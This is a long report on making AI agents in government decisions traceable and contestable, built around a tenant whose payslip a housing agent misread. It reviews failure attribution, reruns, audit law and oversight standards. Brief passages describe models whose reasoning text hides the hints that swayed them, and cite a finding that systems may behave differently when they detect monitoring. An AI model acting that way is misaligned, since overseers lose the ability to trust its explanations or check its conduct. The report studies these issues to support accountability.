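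The planted errors come from Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed. Such errors are far easier to find. One model that simply read the whole log found 17.9% of the deciding steps in the original Who&When runs and 69.7% in the Pro runs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) identifies one likely reason. In the two Pro systems that record the agent's reasoning, a simple word-counting program that looked at each step in isolation found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of those systems, the reasoning text stopped at the inserted error, so a rule that always chose the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. An agency that tests its own tools with planted errors has to make sure that only the error itself distinguishes the altered step.

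The 52.7% result on the original runs is therefore a better guide to current performance, and *BLADE* (2026) reports a similar average of 57.6% over five sets of runs. Software with this accuracy can shortlist steps for an official to examine, but it would pick the wrong step nearly half the time, so it cannot supply the reasons in a letter.

Many offices may not need it. Barke and colleagues' annotators took 20 to 24 minutes to diagnose a failed run by hand. At that speed, an official could work through all 500 of the housing office's wrong decisions in under 30 working days, although finding those decisions is much harder than explaining them.

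People also disagree about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who labelled 289 runs independently differed in up to about 60% of cases. Sometimes one expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. The paper argues that models have scored badly at identifying the step largely because the tests accept only one answer.

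Which step counts as the decisive failure also depends on the definition. In the tenant's case, it is the misread payslip under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later step if it was supposed to catch the mistake. If the office's procedure required the agent to compare the new income with the tax record, the decisive failure would be the missing comparison. The tenant's appeal succeeds under either definition because the income figure was wrong. But if one firm supplied the payslip reader and another the workflow, the choice of definition could determine who pays.

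No method can find a step whose content is missing from the trace. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) simulated 216 runs in which an agent picked up a reference to the wrong record and a later step updated that record without any error. They gave each run to five language models several times, with different fields hidden. With only the fields that correspond directly to generic OpenTelemetry conventions, the models detected failed runs almost perfectly but located the origin of the failure at most 0.5% of the time. With the full trace, they located it in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. When only the content of the agent's choices was hidden, no model located the origin in any run.

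The simulated workflow was simple and the selection of OpenTelemetry fields was deliberately narrow, so these figures apply to an office that switched content capture off, but not necessarily to every trace in that format. Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs with different origins but identical visible evidence, and two of the five models still named a single origin every time. A tool for appeals has to be able to report that the evidence fits two explanations.

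### Running the agent again

The official might give the agent the same payslip again. If the agent now reads "monthly", that proves little about what it did in March. Language models usually pick each word fragment at random from the likely ones, and switching this randomness off does not make a rented model repeat itself exactly. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, attributes this to the way servers process many customers' requests in batches. The batch size varies with the load, and a different size can change the order in which the computer adds rounded numbers. This can slightly change the sum, which can tip the choice between two almost equally likely fragments.

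By May, the provider may also have retired the model used in March. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, therefore treats a rerun a month later as a new experiment. If the data has changed as well, a rerun would show how the agent handles a new figure rather than how it reached the decision the tenant asked about.

Even a rerun that reaches the same decision may get there differently. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs on invented financial tasks. In one set-up, the agent made the same decision in all three attempts on 84% of cases, but called its tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case it decided three times to quarantine a faulty record, but only the first run included a call to alert a human. An agency that compared only the final decisions would have missed this difference. Full agreement also becomes less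 likely as the number of runs increases. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three runs all agree 73% of the time and eight runs only 43%.

An office can repeat a run exactly by playing back its log. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that answers each repeated request with the recorded reply instead of calling the model again. Playback would confirm that the housing software turns "1,200, weekly" into the March letter, which is useful if someone suspects a fault in the supplier's code, but it cannot show what else the model might have done.

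An agency that runs a model on its own computers can also make the model's output repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a widely used program for running models now has a mode that does this, with an average slowdown of about 34%. The agency would have to run the original cases in this mode too, and keep the model's files until the last appeal is over.

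Rerunning the model many times can still show how often it makes the same error, which matters to other tenants. If it misreads this payslip in 3 out of 100 attempts, the tenant was unlucky, but if it does so in 95, it can't reliably read the layout, and everyone with the same employer is probably affected. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this idea to whole runs. The software keeps the earlier steps unchanged, has the model redo one step, and lets the run continue. It repeats this to measure how often the bad result returns.

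Redoing an early, harmless step also gives every later step another chance to succeed, so a better result does not prove that the early step was at fault. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a second attempt still makes a clear difference. In the tenant's run, that would be the step that reads the payslip, since the wrong number determines everything that follows. Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with a known cause. The method also requires stand-ins for the real tools, so that letters are not actually sent each time the run is repeated.

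### What the model wrote about its reasons

If the trace includes the model's reasoning text, the official may find a sentence explaining why the pay was weekly. Researchers test such text by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In one 2025 experiment, models trained to reason before answering mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

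Later results are better but still poor. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open models had followed a misleading hint. A reader of the final answers alone would have missed the hint's influence more than half the time. In 11.8% of cases, the model mentioned the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer. Exact rates are not very reliable because they depend on how researchers score the text. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one scoring method rated 69.7% of responses faithful and another 82.6%.

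Reasoning text tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, according to the research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). On easier questions, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing its reasoning afterward. Reading a payslip is easy for a current model, so its text about the pay period may not show why it read the payslip as it did.

The official can still use the model's explanation as a lead. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that an AI system's explanations cite specific evidence, that officials check the citations against the file, and that they use similar cases to test claims about what drove a decision. If the model misread a payslip as weekly and wrote that "Wk 12" at the top indicated weekly pay, the office could remove those characters from a copy and run it several times. If the misreading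 disappears, the explanation was probably right.

### What the tenant, a judge and an auditor need

The tenant needs one page that gives the figure the office used, the document it came from, how the office read that document, and how to object. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* points out that an explanation can be faithful to the rules and still offer the person no way to change the outcome. If the office had told her, "We treated 1,200 as your weekly pay," she could have ended the dispute with a phone call.

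The evidence needed depends on the kind of review. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) explains the two main kinds in Australian law. In a merits review, the tribunal looks at the facts, the law and the policy, and can make a fresh decision. It needs evidence about the person's circumstances, such as a payslip, more than the agent's trace. In a judicial review, the court considers only whether the process was lawful, and can send the case back to the agency. The trace matters much more in this kind of review because decision-makers must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and the trace can show whether the agent ignored something relevant, such as a tax record.

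*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) argues that a reviewer, such as a judge, can examine the data that went into a decision, the inferences drawn from them and the outputs that officials relied on, without understanding the system's technical components.

An auditor needs to choose cases freely and search the traces by fields such as pay period and model version. Long passages of reasoning text are much less useful for this.

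### The Dutch parents and their files

The Dutch tax authority reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents. It often demanded a whole year's money back over a small error or a missing document, and treated many parents as fraudsters. A parliamentary committee described the affair in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

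Software gave parents' applications a risk score and passed the riskiest to officials for checking. The Dutch data-protection authority found in 2020 that the software had unlawfully used applicants' citizenship (Dutch or not) as one of its indicators. The officials' checks did not expose this. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who reviewed a high-scoring application received no information about why the score was high. The official could therefore hardly explain the score to the parents.

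Asking for their files did not help parents much either. In late 2019, a group whose benefits the authority had stopped in 2014 received their files with large parts blacked out.

The housing office could repeat both failures even if its trace of the tenant's run were perfect. The trace begins with the instruction to review her award, so if a risk score from another system had prompted the review, the trace alone would not show why she was chosen. The office would need to record the score, its main factors and its version with the instruction. It should also keep other people's data separate from the start, so that it can give the tenant her trace without redacting much of it.

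### The Horizon prosecutions

Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to Britain's Post Office. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office often held the sub-postmaster responsible, and it obtained about 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in *Hamilton v Post Office*. The court found that the reliability of Horizon's data had been essential to these prosecutions, and that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or disclose what it knew.

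Much of the evidence in the Post Office cases existed in a usable form, unlike the Dutch parents' risk scores. Fujitsu kept detailed audit data on the transactions in each branch. The Post Office had to request these data and pay for requests above a yearly quota, and in many prosecutions it never obtained them. Sub-postmasters had to explain the shortfalls they saw on screen but could not extract the data themselves.

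The audit data were also less conclusive than they looked. For years the Post Office denied that anyone could change a branch's accounts from outside. In the *Horizon Issues* judgment of December 2019, the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could do so without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that in the older version of Horizon such an entry could look as if it came from the branch. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing in that case. Besides a trace of the branch's transactions, a defendant therefore needed to know who else had access and what faults Fujitsu had already found.

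English law made it harder for defendants to challenge computer records. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defendant could challenge the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence. In January 2025, the government asked for views on changing the presumption.

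*The use of data from information systems in court proceedings* (2026) argues that a fair trial requires both sides to have equal access to information about how an AI system produced or processed evidence. For the housing agent, this suggests that if the office relies on the agent's finding of fact and the tenant disputes it, the office should have to disclose the trace and any known faults before the tribunal accepts the finding.

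### Does accountability depend on traceability?

The claim that trustworthy AI in government remains an aspiration without traceability rests on three premises:

1. A public body is accountable for a decision only if people can contest its reasons.
2. To contest the reasons, somebody has to establish what the decision-maker did.
3. When an AI agent did the work, those facts survive only if a system recorded them at the time.

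If all three are true, nobody can test a promise of accountability for an agent that leaves no trace.

The first premise holds for a benefits system as a whole, though not for every dispute. If a tribunal decides the tenant's case afresh, it can restore the amount she is legally entitled to even if no one learns what went wrong. But she needed the office's reasons to know that an appeal was worthwhile, and a fresh decision in her case does not help the other tenants whose payslips the agent misread.

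The second premise is the weakest. The tenant can win with her payslip alone, since it proves her wage whatever the agent did. A student accused under Robodebt could have disproved the averaged income with her fortnightly payslips, if she had kept them. But people do need facts about the process when they complain that the office ignored evidence or discriminated, when two organisations blame each other, and when only the other side holds the evidence. The Dutch parents could not have proved from their own papers that their nationality had raised their risk score, nor could the sub-postmasters prove from theirs that a shortfall was a software fault.

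The third premise is the strongest. A human clerk can answer questions, however badly she remembers the case, and a program with fixed rules gives the same result when someone runs it again. An agent may not reliably do either, so the facts have to be recorded somewhere, though not all in the agent's own trace, because the tax authority and the print service keep logs too. Zhu and Pu's experiment supports the premise directly, since models that could not see the agent's choices never found the origin of the failure.

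The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the slogan. An office can find out without any traces that 99% of its agent's decisions are correct, by having caseworkers decide a random sample of the same cases. But without traces it can't show a particular person that the agent reached the decision in her case lawfully, or efficiently find the others who suffered the same error. Traceability is therefore essential if "trustworthy" means answerable to the person affected, and not just accurate on average.

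Another objection is that record-keeping can become a ritual. Caputo describes how American courts, unable to judge technical decisions themselves, began checking agencies' procedures and records instead. Agencies responded with defensive documentation. Revising one limit on air pollution took three years and 700,000 public comments, and produced a 200-page preamble where the law asks for a "concise general statement". AI agents could make this worse, because they make text so easy to produce that an office could answer every complaint with thousands of pages. An office could test whether a trace is more than ritual by planting an error in a closed case and seeing whether an appeals officer who doesn't know the case can find it within an hour.

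Having information also does not give anyone the power to act on it. In 2017, the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the authority's harsh treatment of 232 families, but the government took more than two years to accept that it had to compensate them. Caputo concedes that better tools will not make legislators oversee an agency if they do not want to.

Caputo answers that being able to understand and attribute a decision is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. This is right, but it could justify any amount of record-keeping, since nobody would ever have to show that a record was useful. The answer is convincing only if there is also a tribunal that can order disclosure, an auditor who can choose cases, and a duty on the agency to correct similar decisions. If the budget can pay for either more detailed traces or free legal advice for claimants, the advice may well do more good.

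### The Model and System Dossier

A trace documents one run, but the sub-postmasters also needed evidence about the system. Caputo proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system they rely on when making rules or deciding cases. It would have nine main parts, which the housing office might fill in as follows.

| Part | For the housing agent |
|---|---|
| Identity and role | Reviews awards; which changes it makes alone and which a caseworker checks |
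| Data | The documents and databases it reads, with known gaps |
| Performance | Error rates, including for different groups of tenants |
| Stress tests | What happened with garbled, unusual or malicious payslips |
| Monitoring plan | How staff watch for drift, and what triggers a review |
| Explanations and traces | What officials can reconstruct about one decision, and the limits of that |
| Change log | Each new model, prompt or data source, with the reason |
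| Responsibility | Who owns the system and who may change or stop it |
| Supplier's terms | Audit rights, access to data and any trade secrets |

The dossier would be longer for an agent that can cut benefits than for one that sorts mail. It would become part of the official record that courts review, so a claimant could argue that the office ignored a known fault or never tested the agent on her kind of payslip. If the supplier claimed trade secrecy, the court could let the claimant's expert read the material in confidence.

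Caputo would also require an agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever it makes a "material" change to the model. A change would count as material if, for example, it substantially altered how many claims succeed, which factors influence the results or how particular groups fare. Without such a rule, an office could in effect tighten its benefit rules by installing a new model without anyone outside knowing.

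If a court found the system unlawful, it could send the matter back for repair and let the decisions stand. Cancelling every decision could create uncertainty for many people who had received the right amount, but Caputo accepts that it may be necessary if the system has systematically denied benefits to people entitled to them.

The most debatable part of the proposal is "deference to audit". Courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decisions is reasonable if the agency keeps its dossier, tests and monitors the system, and obtains independent verification. Challengers could still win by identifying specific flaws. The presumption would reward agencies for testing, and one evaluation can serve thousands of cases.

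But the presumption resembles the one that hurt the sub-postmasters. A housing agent that is right in 99% of reviews might well pass its audit, and a tenant whose case is in the other 1% would then face an official presumption that the agent was right. Individual claimants are also the least able to find specific flaws in a technical dossier. A court could avoid this by deferring to the audit only on whether the agent was fit for use, not on whether it read a particular payslip correctly.

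## What laws and government standards require, and what agencies do

Caputo's dossier is only a proposal, but several governments already have rules on what agencies must record and monitor when they use AI. Some of these rules are law, some are orders from the centre of government to other departments, and some are advice. None of them would clearly have required the housing office to keep the entry that exposes its agent's error, which shows "Pay for the month: 1,200" next to the model's reading, "weekly".

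### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which it lists in Annex III. One field on the list is access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. There, the Act names systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The housing agent is high-risk because it reduces benefits.

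Other agents in the same office might not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Article 6(3) exempts a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. The exemption could cover an agent that lists missing documents, but probably not one that checks applicants' assets, as in Borken, because European data-protection law counts automated evaluation of a person's economic situation as profiling.

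An agency can also become a provider without meaning to. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes draft guidance on general-purpose products, including platforms for building agents. Under the draft, providers of these products take on the high-risk duties unless their documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. Suppliers will presumably add that exclusion. If the housing office still builds a benefits agent on such a platform, Article 25 can make the office the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

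The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, says the logs must help identify situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so the provider of a benefits agent must decide for itself which events are "relevant".

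There is a good argument that Article 12 requires logs that would reveal the misread payslip, because nobody can monitor a benefits agent properly without seeing what information it took from the documents. But a provider could reply that a log showing six operations marked OK already meets the requirement to record events, and no court can settle the question until the duty applies.

**Retention.** Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26 the deployer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The tenant complained in May about a letter sent in March, so her log would still exist. If she had noticed the lower payment only in October, the office could lawfully have deleted the log by then.

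**Monitoring and incidents.** The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervisory authority. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

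After selling a system, the provider must carry out *post-market monitoring*, which the Act, as quoted in the appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, defines as everything providers do to collect and review experience from its use. Article 72 requires a plan for this monitoring. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. One misread payslip probably isn't a serious incident, but an agent that repeatedly misread foreign payslips, and so discriminated against the people who have them, could well cause one.

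Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* sets out a person's right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The tenant could reasonably argue that the weekly reading was a main element. Article 86 doesn't require the office to keep a log, but the office would struggle to answer her if it had switched content capture off.

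### When the European duties begin

The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many agencies will have more time, because a system on the market before December 2027 is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption applies to a type and model of system, so if one copy is sold before the deadline, later copies are also exempt. A city could therefore buy such an agent in 2028 and have until August 2030 to comply. The exemption is hard to apply to agents because their providers replace the underlying language model every few months.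 It is unclear under the regulation whether a new model is a significant design change, so an agency that relies on the exemption takes a legal risk with each update.

Articles 72, 73 and 86 are in another chapter of the Act, and the amendments did not change its start date. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026. But a tenant who relied on Article 86 today would probably lose, because it concerns high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing systems is a further obstacle, since it covers the whole Act apart from its outright bans.

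For now, data-protection law gives the tenant more. People in the EU can already ask for meaningful information about the logic of a significant decision that a machine made alone. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. It held that meaningful information means the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The housing agent cut the tenant's award on its own, so she could use this right. The right would be much less certain to apply in the German pilots, where a caseworker makes the final decision.

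One of the European Union's 2026 amendments already helps with audits of outcomes by ethnicity or religion. The new Article 4a allows deployers of high-risk systems to use data on these characteristics where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An office may do this only if other data would not be good enough. It may not pass the data to anyone else, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The article does not require offices to use the data, so an office can still choose not to audit outcomes by ethnicity or religion.

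### The United States

American federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, issued by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) replaced a 2024 memorandum, and OMB does not appear to have replaced M-25-21 since.

The memorandum's strictest rules apply to *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that this includes deciding claims for critical benefits, checking continued eligibility and detecting fraud. Having a person approve each decision does not take a system out of the category. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

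- Test the system before deployment.
- Complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and the official accepting the risk signs.
- Monitor performance and harmful effects, with periodic human review.
- Train the people who operate the system.
- Ensure human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
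- Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following these practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it each year and publish a summary. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, but the memorandum sets no maximum scale or duration.

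If a federal agency ran the housing agent, the memorandum would treat it as high-impact but would not require the log entry showing that it misread the payslip. Agencies must develop processes for traceability only "where possible", and this requirement applies to the evaluation of the system, not to each run. The impact assessment might mention that the agent sometimes misreads payslips, but it wouldn't identify this particular error.

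Vought's memorandum states that it governs agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public, so the tenant could not enforce it. It also does not apply to a city's housing office. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover a federal version of Michigan's MiDAS, which used fixed logic trees. That is a serious omission, given how much harm such systems have done.

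### Australia

The Australian Government has extended its AI technical standard with an addendum on agents. The addendum distinguishes between what agencies "must" and "should" do, and it has one criterion on monitoring in each category.

Under criterion AGT.8.1, agencies must continuously monitor individual agents, their interactions with their environment, and the whole system. This "may include" monitoring for goal drift, actions outside the agent's permissions, unusual behaviour, the sequence of actions, failed tool calls, stale or poisoned memory, and high use of tokens or computing power. Under AGT.8.2, agencies should set up a *control tower*, a central layer that shows which agents are running, what they cost and whether they comply with the rules. Audit trails are optional, because the control tower is itself only recommended and they are only listed among the features it may have.

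The duty to monitor is also weaker than the word "must" suggests. An agency could meet it with alerts for failed calls and slow replies, which the tenant's run would not have triggered. The duty also appears in an addendum that agencies using agents are only advised to apply, together with the main standard.

The main standard, the Australian Government's *Statement 4*, requires end-to-end auditability, which it defines as the ability to trace and inspect the decisions and processes in a system's life cycle. That would naturally include how an agent read a payslip. But the standard lists all its specifics about logs under "may include", and one of the items is "enabling or disabling the capture of system inputs and outputs". An agency could apparently switch off capture of the content that exposes the housing agent's error and still count its logging as properly configured.

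### Britain, Singapore and American cities

British government departments have to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out what goes into the record, including the tool's purpose, its data, its risks and the role of human staff. A record for the housing agent would contain nothing about the tenant's case, but she could learn from it that the agent exists and how the office supervises it, which might prompt her to ask the right questions.

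The British government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, gives officials non-binding guidance on designing and running AI systems. One of its ten principles is to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. The binding rules are in data-protection law. If a machine alone makes a significant decision about someone, the organisation must tell them and let them comment, contest the decision and have a person review it.

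Singapore published a voluntary governance framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what agents can access, keep people meaningfully accountable, test and monitor the agents, and give users the information they need to use them responsibly.

*Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), published by the Urban Institute, a think tank, is the closest of these documents to the housing office's situation. It addresses US states and cities that build agents for non-experts to use, or assemble them from other suppliers' parts. One of its four principles is to create an accessible audit trail. It describes its recommendations as goals that small teams may not be able to meet in full, and recommends that they document what they have left out and why. An office that followed this advice but did not record what its agent read would at least have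 to document that omission, which others might then challenge.

| Rules | Force | Would they have required the misreading in the record? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, mostly from December 2027 | Arguably, under Article 12 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Binds federal agencies | No |
| Australian technical standard and addendum | "Must" for auditability and monitoring, with the details optional | Arguably, but content capture is optional |
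| British transparency standard | Binds departments | No, since it describes tools and not cases |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | No |
| Urban Institute playbook | Voluntary | No, but it recommends an audit trail |

### Why the rules are vague

The officials who write these rules have no established practice to copy. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) set out to find what was known. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the report as NIST AI 800-4.

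The centre held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts from universities and industry, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Staff also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted participants' remarks and passages from the papers by subject, which produced six categories of monitoring.

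| Category | What it asks | Main gaps and obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few confirmed right answers to compare live results with; no agreed baselines; drift is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many machines; indirect costs that nobody tracks |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little research on how people and systems influence each other; people ignore requests for feedback |
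| Security | Can it resist attack and misuse? | A system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Changing and conflicting policies; little tracking of breaches of suppliers' terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people? | No agreed measures; incident reports miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Other problems affect all six. There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and one participant complained that "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Organisations share little about incidents, partly because the information is commercially valuable or embarrassing. Suppliers change their products faster than customers can adapt their checks. Monitoring costs money, and people who can do it well are hard to hire. Monitoring can also invade the privacy of the people it is meant to protect.

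The lack of known correct answers would be the biggest problem for the housing office, since it has to recheck cases to get them. When nobody has agreed what to measure, an agency will tend to measure what its software already counts, such as failed calls.

NIST AI 800-4 maps opinions and does not measure what organisations do. It lists problems but sets no requirements, so an agency cannot comply with it. Human factors made up a larger share of the remarks at the workshops than of the literature. Rao and colleagues infer that researchers may have neglected the subject, but the difference could also reflect who attended. Compliance drew comparatively few remarks and papers, which is probably the most worrying gap for a benefits office, because it has to show a court that it followed the law.

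### What the contract decides

The contract with the supplier determines what the logs contain where the rules don't specify it. It also determines whether the agency has to keep logs, because Article 26 covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the supplier hosts everything, the agency may have no logs to keep. The supplier then has to keep them under Article 19, and supervisors can demand them, but that article doesn't give the agency a right to see them. The agency can solve this by making the logs its property in the contract.

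The American memorandum advises agencies to keep their rights to government data, avoid depending on one supplier, and stop suppliers from training commercial products on government data without permission. It also suggests contract terms on monitoring performance, but it doesn't mention access to logs of individual decisions. If an agency can't see a system's code, model or data, it may test the system by sending it queries and observing the outputs. This works before launch, but it can't show how the system made a particular decision in the past.

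In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue that principles such as accountability have no effect on suppliers until a buyer turns them into clauses it can test. The paper is conceptual and has no evidence from real contracts. Its traceability requirements cover inputs, outputs and reasons, the model version, the person or component responsible for each action, and auditors' access to the records. Its example clause, for a public case-handling system, requires a log of every AI recommendation and of the final decision. In the housing case, that log would show "cut the award" as both the recommendation and the decision, but would not include the payslip.

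A better clause would name the values that matter. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of contract term, and the housing office could use each of them:

- As a mandatory requirement, the agent logs every figure it takes from a document, with the unit, the period and a reference to the document.
- As a criterion for choosing between bidders, the office scores how quickly its appeals staff can find an error in each bidder's sample traces.
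- As a condition of acceptance, the office runs a set of closed cases with planted errors and pays only when the log shows each one.

Smaller cities may lack the bargaining power to insist on such terms with a large supplier. Buying jointly or copying a national model contract would help.

### Who reports when each side sees half

Suppose the provider updates the model in March and the agent starts to misread monthly wages on one employer's payslips. The housing office receives the complaints and can check the documents, but it may not know that the model changed. The provider knows about the update and might see similar errors in ten other cities, but its data doesn't show that the wages were monthly. Both could therefore reasonably believe that they have no incident to report.

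The AI Act gives duties to both providers and deployers. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must investigate and make its own report. Under the European Commission's text, a deployer that can't reach the provider takes on the provider's reporting duty. These duties begin only when somebody recognises an incident, so they depend heavily on how seriously the provider takes post-market monitoring. A provider that never asks its customers about wrong decisions will have little to report. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties begin.

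The 2026 amendments split supervision between national authorities and the AI Office, a European Commission body. The provider reports to the AI Office if the same company or corporate group developed both the language model and the agent, and to a national authority otherwise. The housing office stays under national supervision in either case, so its report and the provider's may go to different authorities. The AI Office must promptly forward the reports it receives to the authority in the provider's country, which may not be the tenant's country.

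A third company often supplies the language model. Article 25 requires the agent's provider to have a written agreement with such suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. Under the amendments, breaking this rule can bring a fine. These rules give the provider some leverage to find out when the model changed.

The contract can fill much of the remaining gap. The housing office could require notice before every change of model, and a reply within a few days whenever it reports a suspected pattern. Both sides should quote the run's identifier in every report, or two accounts of one failure may look like unrelated problems. Either side should also be able to report a suspected failure before they agree on who was at fault.

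### What agencies do in practice

Most public bodies did not design their oversight for systems that act continuously. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, which can veto a project. These units become involved when a project starts, enters a new stage or uses new data, and oversight largely stops once they approve it.

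These units and project teams often had an adversarial relationship, and some teams cut back their plans before the units saw them. Few of the organisations had rules specific to AI, such as logging requirements, and only one official knew of an AI governance body with formal authority in their organisation. Projects went better where legal and technical staff worked in the same team. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that departments using agents must do much of the daily oversight themselves, with some central control, because an agent produces too many events for a separate unit to consider each one.

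The six interviewees are too few to represent German government, and all of them came from a course on AI in the public sector that the lead researcher coordinated. They were probably better informed than most of their colleagues, which makes the lack of logging rules more worrying. The interviews also suggest that agencies establish proper oversight only where the law requires it. If so, the 16-month delay to the European duties means that many offices will run agents for that time without the logs the Act would have required.

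Agencies also have a simpler duty to list the AI they use, and their public inventories have had gaps. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported using AI. In Britain, a parliamentary committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 algorithmic transparency records. Both findings predate the spread of AI agents, and agencies may have improved since. Even a complete inventory shows only that a system exists, so an auditor would still need the system's logs to see what it did.

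Australian agencies publish statements about their use of AI. The independent APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* page tracks changes to the statement of that department, which was one of those involved in Robodebt. A language model summarises each change. In February 2026, the tracker recorded a new table of the department's progress on the government's mandatory AI requirements. Most items were "In development", with deadlines as late as December. By July, the department had appointed a senior chief AI officer, published a strategy and banned AI outside approved uses. It was also piloting software for building agents.

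The statement now contains all eight items required by the standard for such statements, but the department has yet to create its planned register of AI uses. A complete statement is therefore weak evidence of compliance. The tracker also calls for some caution, because its July summary lists the department's promise to set performance measures for every use of AI as dropped, while the tracker's current list of commitments still includes it.

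The department's most useful disclosure, from September, describes how it uses AI to turn scanned and handwritten applications to the National Redress Scheme into machine-readable text. The scheme compensates people who were sexually abused as children in institutions. Before anyone makes a decision, authorised staff must check the text against the original application, which prevails if the two differ. With the same check, someone in the housing office would have seen the word "month" before the agent changed the award.
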